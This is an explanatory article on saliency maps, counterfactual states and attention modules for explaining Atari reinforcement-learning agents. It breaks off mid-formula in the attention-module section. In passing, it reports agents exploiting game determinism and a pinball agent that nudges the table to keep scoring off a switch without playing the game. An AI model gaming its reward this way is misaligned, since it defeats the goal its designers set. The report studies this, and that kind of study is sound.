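# Saliency maps and counterfactual states for explaining deep reinforcement learning agents, and the human effort required to read them

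## How an Atari agent decides, and what it means to explain a decision

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to act by trial and error. The network, called the agent, receives a description of its situation, picks an action, and sometimes collects a reward. Training adjusts the network's weights so that rewards come more often. For more than a decade, researchers have usually tested such agents on Atari 2600 video games, which the agents play from the pixels on the screen. Many play better than people do, but it is hard to find out why an agent makes a given move because the decision depends on a great many weights. Researchers have often tried to explain these decisions with images. A saliency map is a heatmap over the game screen that shows how much each area affects the agent's output. A counterfactual state is a version of the screen, changed as little as possible,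 in which the agent would choose a different action.

### The vocabulary

At each step of play, the agent receives a state s, which for an Atari agent is one or more screen images, and selects an action a, which is a joystick position with or without the button pressed. The game then returns a reward r, normally the change in score, and the next state. The agent's policy π is its rule for turning a state into an action, or into a probability for every action.

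The agent is trained to achieve a large return, which is the discounted sum of its future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a common setting for Atari agents, a point received a hundred decisions from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a point received immediately.

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage of a is Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better a is than following the policy from s.

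### One decision, from screen to joystick

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) sets out to explain a Space Invaders agent. That agent is a convenient example because it is small and similar in design to the agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a widely used kind of saliency map for Atari games.

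The Atari console stores the full state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. From these, an emulator, a program that imitates the console, draws a colour image 160 pixels wide and 210 high, sixty times a second. Preprocessing then turns each frame grey, shrinks it, crops it to 80 × 80 pixels (84 × 84 for other agents) and rescales each pixel value to between 0 and 1. Analysts usually see a heatmap on top of the full-colour frame, so they have more visual information than the agent had.

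A single frame also doesn't show motion, so one still image of Pong can't show which way the ball is moving. Olson and colleagues give their agent a stack of the last four frames, which makes 25,600 numbers in all. The agents of Greydanus and colleagues receive one frame at a time and carry a memory forward in a recurrent layer, a part of the network whose contents persist from step to step. This makes them harder to explain, because part of the reason for a move may be in the memory and not on the current screen. Greydanus called this a major limitation of the technique in a blog post on the work.

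The image then passes through four convolutional layers. Each layer slides 32 small filters, 3 × 3, across its input in strides of two and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The grid's side halves each time, from 80 to 40, 20, 10 and 5, which leaves 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 numbers. Each of these still comes from a particular patch of the screen. A fully connected layer then mixes all 800 into a vector of 256 numbers, the latent representation z, whose entries no longer correspond to particular places in the image.

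Any information about the screen that affects the agent's choice of action must pass through those 256 numbers. Olson and colleagues therefore split the agent into two parts at this point. The first, A(s) = z, compresses the state into the vector z, and the second, π(z), turns z into action probabilities. To generate a counterfactual state, they start by changing z.

The final layer converts z into one number for each available action, plus one extra. The action numbers are the logits, raw scores of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. When one logit is much larger than the rest, its probability stays close to 1 even if the logit changes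 substantially, so a method that measures changes in probability can miss a change that a method based on logits would detect.

The extra number is the agent's estimate of V(s). The agent chooses an action according to the probabilities, and the emulator repeats it for a few frames (seven in this agent's Space Invaders, four or five in most published work) before the agent chooses again. At four frames per action, an agent makes fifteen decisions a second.

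### Actor-critic and value-based agents

An agent with these two outputs is an actor-critic agent, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the value estimate. The best-known training method for such agents is A3C, which Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Many copies of the agent play in parallel. Every few steps, the algorithm adds the rewards received to the critic's estimate of the rewards still to come, and compares the total with the critic's earlier prediction. The action becomes more probable in that state if the total is higher than the prediction, and less probable if it is lower. A2C is the same method with the copies synchronized. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested saliency maps on A2C agents in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*.

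Value-based agents have no separate policy output. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, introduced the original one, the deep Q-network (DQN). Its last layer gives a Q-value for every action in a single pass, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for a small share of random moves made to explore. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state, so the target depends partly on the network's own estimates. *Rainbow* (2017), by Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, combined DQN with six later improvements. One of them predicts probabilities over 51 possible returns for each action and uses the mean return as the Q-value.

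The type of agent determines which outputs a saliency map can explain. An actor-critic agent outputs a policy and a value estimate, so Greydanus and colleagues draw two maps per frame, blue for the policy and red for the value. They found that the actor and the critic generally depend on very different regions of the frame. For a value-based agent, the natural quantity to measure is the change in Q-values.

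Q-values are measured in expected discounted reward, whereas logits have no unit, but that reward is seldom in game points. Scores differ so much between games that Mnih and colleagues (2013) counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. An agent trained this way has no incentive to prefer the high-value ship at the top of Space Invaders to an ordinary alien.

### Why Atari

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that made the Atari console a standard testbed. Through a single interface to dozens of the more than 500 existing games, a program can choose among 18 joystick actions and read the screen and score. The researchers wanted to test general competence, using games that were varied, interesting to people, and made by developers with no stake in the research.

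Other properties of Atari games matter more for explanation. A Breakout screen holds a ball, a paddle and a wall of bricks, and a person with no training can name each of them and say which one a bright patch on a saliency map covers. The score measures an agent's skill independently of the explanation. Researchers usually report it on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference player. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the random and human scores as 1.7 and 30.5 in Breakout, and −20.7 and 14.6 in Pong. An experimenter can also save the emulator's state and return to the same moment as often as needed. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, which reimplements a few of the games and exposes the position of every object, so that an experimenter can move the bricks and leave everything else unchanged.

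Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, pointed out that the original Atari emulator is fully deterministic, so an agent can score highly by memorising a good sequence of actions. Such an agent may hardly use the screen, in which case its saliency maps would reveal very little. They recommended "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. They also warned that a high score doesn't necessarily mean good play, since in some games an agent can circle endlessly for small rewards and ignore what a human would see as the goal.

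Atari games are old, but researchers still use them to compare AI systems. *AtariBench* (2026) compared reinforcement learning agents, each trained for a single game, with vision-language models, which are general-purpose systems that take in images and text. The reinforcement learning agents came first on 14 of 16 games.

### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

An agent superficially resembles an image classifier because it takes in an image and outputs one choice. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this similarity let researchers borrow saliency maps from classifiers with little adaptation. But agents differ from classifiers in how they learn and in how their decisions are connected over time, which causes problems for this approach.

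A classifier learns from images with correct labels, so when it calls a cat a dog, the analyst knows that something went wrong and can look for the cause. Atari frames have no such labels, and the agent, as Hessel and colleagues put it, "is never directly told the best action". It has only the reward, which may be sparse and noisy and may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. The analyst doesn't know the best action either, and relies on a personal sense of good play. This standard is unreliable because, as *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) notes, agents can learn high-scoring behaviour that is unintuitive and unlike a human solution. A strange heatmap might come from a defective agent or from a strong one with an unfamiliar strategy.

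Watching an agent play is not enough to show how it decides. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with extra pixels at the top that encoded an expert's move, and others on frames where those pixels were random. They could not tell the two kinds apart by their behaviour.

An agent's decisions also depend on one another. The usual theory of classification treats each image as independent of the others, whereas the frames an agent sees depend on what it did earlier. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a coloured key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. A good explanation of why the agent now steps right is that it picked up the blue key some time ago. The reason for an action could also be a goal the agent has yet to reach, or a trade-off, such as speed against the danger of crossing ice. A heatmap of the current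 frame does not show any of these reasons.

Methods that search the training data for a similar case are harder to apply to an agent, which has no fixed training set. Olson and colleagues needed a dataset to search for a comparison method, and had to let the agent play for 25 million steps to build it.

Atrey and colleagues point out that people read a classifier's saliency map to learn which pixels mattered for one label, but read an agent's maps over many frames and draw conclusions about what the network represents and what it is trying to do. The computation behind the map is much the same in both cases, so these broader conclusions about agents need other evidence.

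### Local and global explanations, and two questions about a frame

A local explanation accounts for a single decision, while a global explanation describes the agent's overall strategy. A global explanation might be a decision tree that imitates the agent, or a policy summary, which is a short selection of states or clips chosen to show how the agent behaves. Saliency maps and counterfactual states are both local. Because the agent makes fifteen decisions a second, each one covers only about a fifteenth of a second of play.

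People who examine an agent mostly want to know about its behavior overall, such as whether it aims at its targets or is fit to use. Olson and colleagues envision acceptance testing in which a person watches a replay, stops at key moments and asks for counterfactual states at those points. That person then has to infer from a handful of moments whether the agent as a whole is acceptable.

In the earlier *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the activations in a DQN's last hidden layer and plotted them with t-SNE. This technique places similar vectors close together in two dimensions, making clusters of related situations visible. Reward curves, which plot the score during training, show that an agent improved but not how it chooses actions. Greydanus and colleagues found t-SNE plots too hard for non-experts and wanted pictures that these readers could use.

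Those pictures address two questions. One is which parts of this frame mattered. A saliency map scores each region using either gradients (how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel) or perturbations (how blurring the region changes the output).

The other question is what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Olson and colleagues define a counterfactual state as a minimally changed version of s in which the policy chooses a′ instead of a. In their opening example, the Space Invaders agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one enemy were removed. This question has been studied less. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five methods that explain through counterfactual states.

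A saliency map and a counterfactual state can identify different features as important. Blurring a region may shift all the logits a lot without changing their order, so the heatmap is bright there even though the agent would make the same move. Conversely, an agent may rely heavily on the position of its own ship, but if the smallest change that alters its action involves only an alien, the counterfactual state does not show that the ship matters. Both methods explain only the current decision. Olson and colleagues leave the long-term effects of a policy to future work, and Gajcin and Dusparic criticize saliency maps for explaining an action only by the current state.

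## Saliency maps from gradients and perturbations

The designer of a saliency method must choose what to change on the screen and which output to measure. Different choices can produce very different maps of the same decision.

### Jacobian saliency

The simplest method takes the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to explain image classifiers. An agent's network is a complicated function of its input, but close to any one frame s₀ a linear function approximates it:

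Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b

The vector w is the derivative ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀, with one entry per pixel. If a pixel's entry is 0.3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.003. The saliency map is w drawn as an image. The method is named after the Jacobian, the full table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives during training, also computes these, so a map takes about one forward and one backward pass through the network.

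*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to Atari agents. Its network is a DQN that splits after the convolutional layers into two streams, one estimating the value of the state and the other the advantage of each action. The paper computed separate saliency maps from the absolute derivatives of the value and of the best action's advantage, and laid each in red over the grey frame. In the driving game Enduro, the value map was bright along the horizon, where new cars appear, and over the score. The advantage map was mostly dark when the road was clear and bright when a car was immediately ahead, which makes sense because steering only matters when the agent could hit something.

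Most Jacobian maps are harder to interpret than these. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows one for a Ms. Pac-Man agent about to move right. The map roughly shows the area that matters, but it isn't clear which objects the agent is responding to or why it goes right.

Jacobian maps are hard to interpret partly because a derivative describes a tiny change to one pixel with all the others held fixed, which doesn't happen in a game. A ball moves as a block of pixels and never becomes 1% dimmer. Greydanus and colleagues note that, in general, changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an unrealistic game frame. Many of the bright specks on a Jacobian map may therefore reflect how the network responds to images it will never receive.

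A derivative also describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, note that it measures which changes would strengthen or weaken an output, not what produced the output. If an agent detects the ball with plenty of margin, dimming the ball slightly changes nothing, so the derivative there is close to zero, even though the agent would play quite differently if the ball vanished.

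Researchers have modified the gradient to get cleaner saliency maps. Guided backpropagation discards every negative gradient as it passes back through the network's hidden units, so only features that increase the output contribute. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at a convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. It averages the gradient over each feature map, sums the maps weighted by these averages, and enlarges the result to the size of the frame.

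Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared these methods on four agents playing Breakout and the submarine game Seaquest. Like Greydanus and colleagues, they found plain gradients very noisy and poorly suited to debugging. They disagree about gradient methods as a whole, because guided backpropagation gave them stable highlights on most frames of a video and helped them find bugs. One network scored more than 3,000 points, which looked healthy, but the gradients through its value stream were strong and chaotic. They traced this to two programming errors, one in how they had linked a layer and one in how they merged the two streams.

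One objection to guided backpropagation is that it may partly redraw the edges in the input whatever the network has learned. Rosynski and colleagues reject this for reinforcement learning agents, but their evidence is mostly their own inspection of the images. The debugging story is stronger evidence because the errors were actually in the code. Grad-CAM did less well in Seaquest, where it failed to highlight the oxygen bar or the rescued divers. *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Sundar, 2018) suggests why it may transfer badly from classifiers. A classifier learns features that belong to a label such as "horse", whereas the states in which an agent chooses "up" may have very little in common.

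### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the tiny change with a visible one. They remove information from a small region of the frame, run the agent again, and measure how far its outputs move. The difficulty is to remove information without adding any. A grey square placed over the ball hides it, but also puts a new object with four sharp edges on the screen. They therefore blur the region:

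Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j)

Iₜ is the current frame, and A(Iₜ) is a copy of it under a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. M(i, j) is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that peaks at pixel (i, j) and falls off as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels (variance 25). ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result is the blurred copy at the centre of the mask and the original frame far away from it, with a mixture in between. In Pong, blurring the ball gives the agent less precise information about its position.

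The policy score for the location is

S_π(t, i, j) = ½‖π_u(I₁:ₜ) − π_u(I′₁:ₜ)‖²

where π_u stands for the logits, I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames up to now, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with only the latest frame perturbed. The double bars mean the length of the vector, so the score is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. Greydanus and colleagues tried the probabilities as well and found that logits gave sharper maps. The value score has the same form:

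S_V(t, i, j) = ½(V(I₁:ₜ) − V(I′₁:ₜ))²

Suppose an agent has three actions with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and that blurring one patch changes them to 1.2, 1.4 and 0.5. The changes are −0.8, +0.4 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.80, and S is half of that, 0.40. The blur also changes the agent's preferred action from the first to the second, which the score doesn't record.

Greydanus and colleagues score one location in every 5 pixels along each side of an 80 × 80 frame, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 perturbed passes through the network, plus one with the frame intact. Scoring every pixel would take 6,400 perturbed passes. The same 257 passes produce both the policy map and the value map, because the network outputs its logits and its value estimate together. A video of 2,000 frames needs 514,000 passes. Greydanus and colleagues then enlarge each 16 × 16 map to the original Atari frame's size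 and add it to one of the frame's colour channels, blue for the policy and red for the value. A bright area is usually larger than the object under it, because each blur spreads well beyond its own patch and overlaps its neighbours.

They hypothesize that these maps are easier to read because of the direction in which they measure change. The difference in logits approximates the slope of the network's output in one direction, from the sharp frame towards the blurred one. A person can always picture moving in that direction as being less certain about what is at a given spot, whereas an unrestricted gradient can point anywhere in the space of possible images. They support the hypothesis by showing Jacobian and blur maps of the same agent side by side.

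The method has built-in limitations. Blurring a patch of uniform black leaves it black, so an empty region far from any object scores zero even if the agent depends on its being empty. The blur changes only the current frame, leaving earlier frames and the agent's memory untouched. The score adds up the changes in all the logits, regardless of which action the agent chose.

### Masking whole objects

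People describe games in terms of objects, and Iyer and colleagues score objects directly. They first locate them by template matching, which slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and records where it fits. They then paint over one object at a time with the background colour and compare Q-values:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

Here a is the action the agent chose, and sₒ is the state with object o painted out. Unlike the blur score, w can be positive or negative. If removing the object lowers the agent's predicted reward, w is positive, and Iyer and colleagues call the object "good". If removing it raises the predicted reward, w is negative, and the object is "bad". The shade of each object on the map shows the sign and size of its w.

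The method needs relatively few passes because a screen has far fewer objects than patches. Iyer and colleagues count 2k passes for k objects, although k + 1 would do, since the intact frame gives the same Q-value each time. But an agent might rely on something missing from the list of templates, and the map would not show it. Sundar, who worked in the same group, later dropped the templates. Her version groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into segments, treats each segment as an object, and fills the hole left by a removed object using the pixels around it. She also reversed the sign, so dark objects in her maps support the chosen action.

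One of her examples comes from Frostbite, in which the player jumps between rows of floating ice. The agent jumps down, and a piece of ice in the bottom row attracts it most strongly. Ice that the agent has already collected has almost no influence. A heatmap made of blurred patches could show that the bottom row matters, but not whether the agent was drawn to it or avoiding it.

Sundar also argues that objects are the right unit. She added noise designed to change the agent's action, and as she reduced the amount allowed, the noise ended up only on pixels that belonged to objects.

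However, an action's Q-value may drop when an object is painted out either because the object matters to that action or because it makes the whole situation better whatever the agent does. The second effect can easily be larger. Wang and colleagues found that in a trained Seaquest agent, the best action's Q-value exceeded the second best's by about 0.04 on average, while the average value of a state was about 15. If painting out an object lowered the state's value by 1%, every Q-value would fall by about 0.15, almost four times the margin between the top two actions, without giving the agent any reason to act differently.

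### SARFA

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to address this problem. A feature should score highly only if perturbing it lowers the value of the chosen action in particular (specificity) and does not mainly change the relative values of the other actions (relevance).

The calculation starts from the Q-values of the original state s and the perturbed state s′, where â is the action the agent chose in s. A softmax turns the Q-values into proportions:

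P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The specificity term is the fall in the chosen action's share, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). If the perturbation raises or lowers all the Q-values equally, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero.

For relevance, the method leaves out the chosen action and takes a softmax over the others, before and after the perturbation. It compares the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. It then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

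K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

K is 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing and falls towards 0 as they are reshuffled. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is small whenever either of its inputs is small. Puri and colleagues also tried the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the minimum, but the harmonic mean best matched chess experts' judgments about which pieces mattered.

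The three perturbations below all start from the earlier example's logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, with the first action chosen, and each has a blur score of 0.40. For SARFA, the logits replace the Q-values.

| What the blur does | Logits afterwards | Blur score | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the chosen action, raises a rival | 1.2, 1.4, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Raises all three equally | 2.516, 1.516, 1.016 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
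| Raises only the third action | 2.0, 1.0, 1.394 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

The two scores nearly match in the top row only by coincidence, because they are on different scales. In the middle row the agent's probabilities do not change, yet the blur map would be as bright there as in the top row. In the bottom row SARFA's score is less than half its top-row score. Most of that drop comes from Δp, so the relevance term K has little effect for changes of this size.

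Puri and colleagues' main example of such a disagreement is a chess position in which the agent is the conventional engine Stockfish. White moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen, and the move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. Puri and colleagues perturb the position by removing one piece at a time. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every move much worse for White, so the blur method's formulas and object saliency both mark it as important. SARFA does not, because the removal affects all moves about equally. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive without changing the value of the chosen move. The policy score of Greydanus and colleagues marks the pawn as salient, but SARFA does not.

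They report the same pattern on a Go board, where the blur method's formula marked nearly all the stones, and on Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, where SARFA's maps were more tightly focused. For the Atari games, they used the pretrained agents that Greydanus (2017) had released with his code. A focused map is easier to read but not necessarily correct. However, in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) later found that SARFA captured action-values best. They also found that the blur score depended little on the network's output layer, and attributed this to the score's pooling of all actions.

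Puri and colleagues acknowledge three limits of SARFA. It works by removing things, so it can't show that an empty square matters, though chess moves are often made because of an empty file. Removing a piece, or a Pong paddle, can also create a state that could never occur in the game. And because SARFA perturbs one feature at a time, it can miss two features that only matter together. The softmax is a further problem in Atari games. When the best two Q-values differ by 0.04, as in Seaquest, the best action's softmax share is only 4% larger than the runner-up's, so Δp may stay tiny even when a perturbation reverses the agent's choice.

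### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an alternative to gradients and perturbations that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed for classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It divides the network's output, such as the Q-value of the chosen action, among the units of each layer in turn, from the top down to the pixels. Each unit i receives Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ, where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the layer above and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j's activation. If a unit holds relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the original output, unlike gradients or blur scores. Each map takes one backward pass, but unlike the blur method, LRP needs access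 to the network's weights and activations, and a suitable rule for each type of layer.

### What Greydanus and colleagues saw in their maps

Greydanus and colleagues trained an A3C agent with a recurrent layer on six games, for 40 million frames each. For the three games in which it beat human scores, Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, they made saliency videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames and noted the strategies that stood out. The conclusions that follow are their interpretations of the videos.

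The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play without saliency maps, the researchers thought it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps suggested a different strategy. As the ball approached, the agent's own paddle was bright and almost nothing else was, not even the ball. After the kill shot, the ball was bright and both paddles were dark, which makes sense because neither paddle could then affect the outcome. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to this one opponent and was exploiting the game's determinism by executing a precise sequence of moves that reliably won the point.

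The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first. The blur changes only the current frame, and a recurrent agent may have the ball's path in memory. A dark ball on the map would then mean that the agent didn't need to see the ball again, which is a sensible strategy against any opponent. A match against a different opponent would test whether the strategy is brittle.

Greydanus and colleagues made a first attempt to measure the role of memory. They shrank the contents of the recurrent layer by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, while in Space Invaders there was no clear pattern. They call the result preliminary, since the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance just before the ball arrives.

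In Space Invaders, they wanted to know whether the agent sprayed shots at dense groups of aliens or aimed at individual ones. The videos suggested that it aimed. One alien would turn blue on the policy map, the value map would later turn red over the same alien, and the agent would shoot it. They interpreted the red as anticipation of the reward. Both maps were also often bright above the agent's ship, an area that might tell the agent whether it has cover or a clear line of fire.

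The best-known reading concerns Breakout, where strong agents tend to dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. The value map showed fairly little saliency until a particular moment, although Greydanus and colleagues had expected likely tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. In their example, the far left of the wall became salient within 20 frames and stayed salient for the next 70. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. A map like this cannot show whether the agent represents a tunnel or whether its value estimate just responds to bricks that are close to breaking. Atrey and colleagues later tested the tunnelling claim by intervening in the game.

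Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to find a stranger strategy in a DQN that plays pinball. The agent moves the ball to a high-scoring switch, then nudges the table gently enough to avoid a tilt while keeping the ball passing back and forth over the switch. The flippers stay dark on the heatmaps throughout the game, and a viewer can easily confirm that the agent doesn't use them by watching it play.

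### Changes during training

Greydanus and colleagues also saved copies of their agents every ten million frames and made maps for each copy, using frames from games the fully trained agents had played. Early maps of Breakout were diffuse. Later, the policy map focused on the ball and paddle, and the value map on the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes. In Space Invaders, the half-trained agents had bright maps around the shield in front of their ship and appeared to fire upwards without aiming. The fully trained agents aimed, even at the high-value ship at the top of the screen. In Pong, the maps shifted slightly towards the ball, which seems slightly inconsistent with the kill-shot example, where the ball is dark.

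These examples come from single agents and selected frames, but later researchers measured the same kind of shift. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained DQNs on Breakout six times and tracked the average relevance of each object's pixels relative to the whole frame. Relevance rose first for the ball, then for the paddle, and at the end of training for the corners where the agents dig through the bricks.

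Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared four training algorithms, with ten agents for each. They labelled the objects in a fixed set of frames and used LRP to compute each object's share of relevance. Because the frames stay the same throughout training, any change in the shares must come from the agent. In Breakout, relevance initially shifted from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle under all four algorithms, before the agents' scores noticeably improved.

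After that the algorithms diverged. The value-based agents, DQN and a variant called QR-DQN, returned to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of the relevance. For the actor-critic agents, A2C and the similar PPO, the bricks had about 20%. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored around 400, so the difference would not have been visible in their scores. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the value-based agents' performance collapsed, while the actor-critic agents played almost as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall or the score display, which had little relevance for any of the agents, had no measurable effect.

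This is much better evidence than a set of selected frames, because the maps predicted how the agents would behave in a new situation. It also qualifies the earlier account of how Breakout agents learn, since the order in which things come to matter to an agent depends partly on the algorithm, and Greydanus and colleagues looked at only one. Beylier and colleagues also found the differences between algorithms when they replaced LRP with gradients, smoothed gradients, or the blur method, so the differences are unlikely to be an artifact of LRP.

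Beylier and colleagues also built their own versions of Pong and followed ten A2C agents on each through training. Relevance went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle, and finally to the agent's own paddle. The agents began to improve at about the time their own paddle became relevant. One version had a second ball that earned no reward, and the agents still gave it some relevance. Given a choice between the two balls, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one.

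### Agents that play badly

Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to look for faults in their Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro agents, which never reached human scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The maps of several partly trained agents were bright over corridors but dark over Ms. Pac-Man herself and over the ghosts, which an agent must track to avoid. Since eating the dots changes how a corridor looks, the researchers suggested that the agents were using the corridors to keep track of their own position.

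This led them to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost earned the agent a reward of zero. The agent could only learn that being caught is bad from the points it failed to score afterwards, since an agent that loses its last life can't eat any more dots. They judged this delayed, indirect signal too sparse for their agent to learn from. The explanation is plausible, but the maps contain no information about rewards. A direct test would be to train another agent with a penalty for being caught and see whether its saliency maps highlight the ghosts.

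In Frostbite, the agent should have been looking at the ice it was about to land on, but the map was bright at the top of the screen, where the level ends. In Enduro, the map was dark over the car the agent needed to avoid and bright over the distant mountains, which Greydanus and colleagues guessed might serve as a navigation aid. By contrast, the advantage map for the dueling network of Wang and colleagues was bright over cars directly ahead, and that network scored about 2,258 in Enduro, against 861 for a human player. The two groups used different kinds of map on different kinds of agent, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the weaker agent was held back by failing to track other cars.

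## Agents trained to show which regions matter

The methods described so far analyse an agent after training. A designer can instead build the saliency map into the network by adding an attention module, a small set of layers that gives each region of the screen a weight and multiplies the region's features by it. The module trains with the rest of the agent using only the game's rewards, and the designer can draw its weights over the screen as a map.

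An agent with an attention module uses its attention weights every time it acts, whereas a blur score plays no part in the agent's decisions. But the attention map may not show why the agent chose an action, because the choice also depends on what the later layers do with the weighted features.

### Region-sensitive Rainbow

*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) adds a region-sensitive attention module to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Rainbow's three convolutional layers turn a stack of four 84 × 84 frames into a 7 × 7 grid with 64 numbers at each location. Plain Rainbow passes this grid straight to the layers that estimate the state's value and the actions' advantages. The new module sits between the grid and those layers.

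Yang and colleagues' network first rescales the 64 numbers at each location to a vector of length 1, so that their overall size doesn't matter. Two layers of 1 × 1 convolutions then turn each vector into two scores, which gives two 7 × 7 score maps, A₁ and A₂. These layers use the same weights at every location, and because the filters are 1 × 1, each score depends only on the features at its own location.

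The module converts the scores to weights between 0 and 1, using either a softmax over the 49 locations or a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), at each location separately. It then multiplies the features by each map of weights, Pₙ, and adds the results:

F = P₁ ⊗ I + P₂ ⊗ I

Here ⊗ multiplies all 64 numbers at a location by that location's weight. The layers that estimate the Q-values receive F in place of I. Since F equals (P₁ + P₂) ⊗ I, their input reflects only the combined weight of each region, not how much each map contributed.

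A 3 × 3 grid with a single score map shows the difference between the two kinds of weight. Each line of the table is a row of the grid.

| Scores | Softmax weights | Sigmoid weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.08 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.73 |
| 0, 3, 0 | 0.03, 0.55, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.95, 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.88 |

The softmax makes the regions' weights sum to 1, so raising one region's score lowers the weights of the others. If the bottom-right score rises from 2 to 4, the centre's weight falls from 0.55 to 0.24, although nothing at the centre has changed. With the sigmoid, the centre's weight stays at 0.95, but regions with a score of 0 still pass on half of their signal, so the map separates regions less sharply. Yang and colleagues used the sigmoid for Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest and the softmax for their other games.

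The last step is to project the weights back onto the screen. Yang and colleagues found that simply stretching the 7 × 7 grid over the frame was highly inaccurate. In their network, each stretched cell covers 12 × 12 pixels, but the features at one location come from a patch of 36 × 36 pixels. The patches' centres are also only 8 pixels apart, while those of the stretched cells are 12 apart, so a weight near the edge of the grid ends up about a dozen pixels too far from the centre.

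They therefore take the highest score in each map and compute its derivative with respect to every pixel:

Gₙ = |∂ maxₗ Aₙₗ / ∂S|

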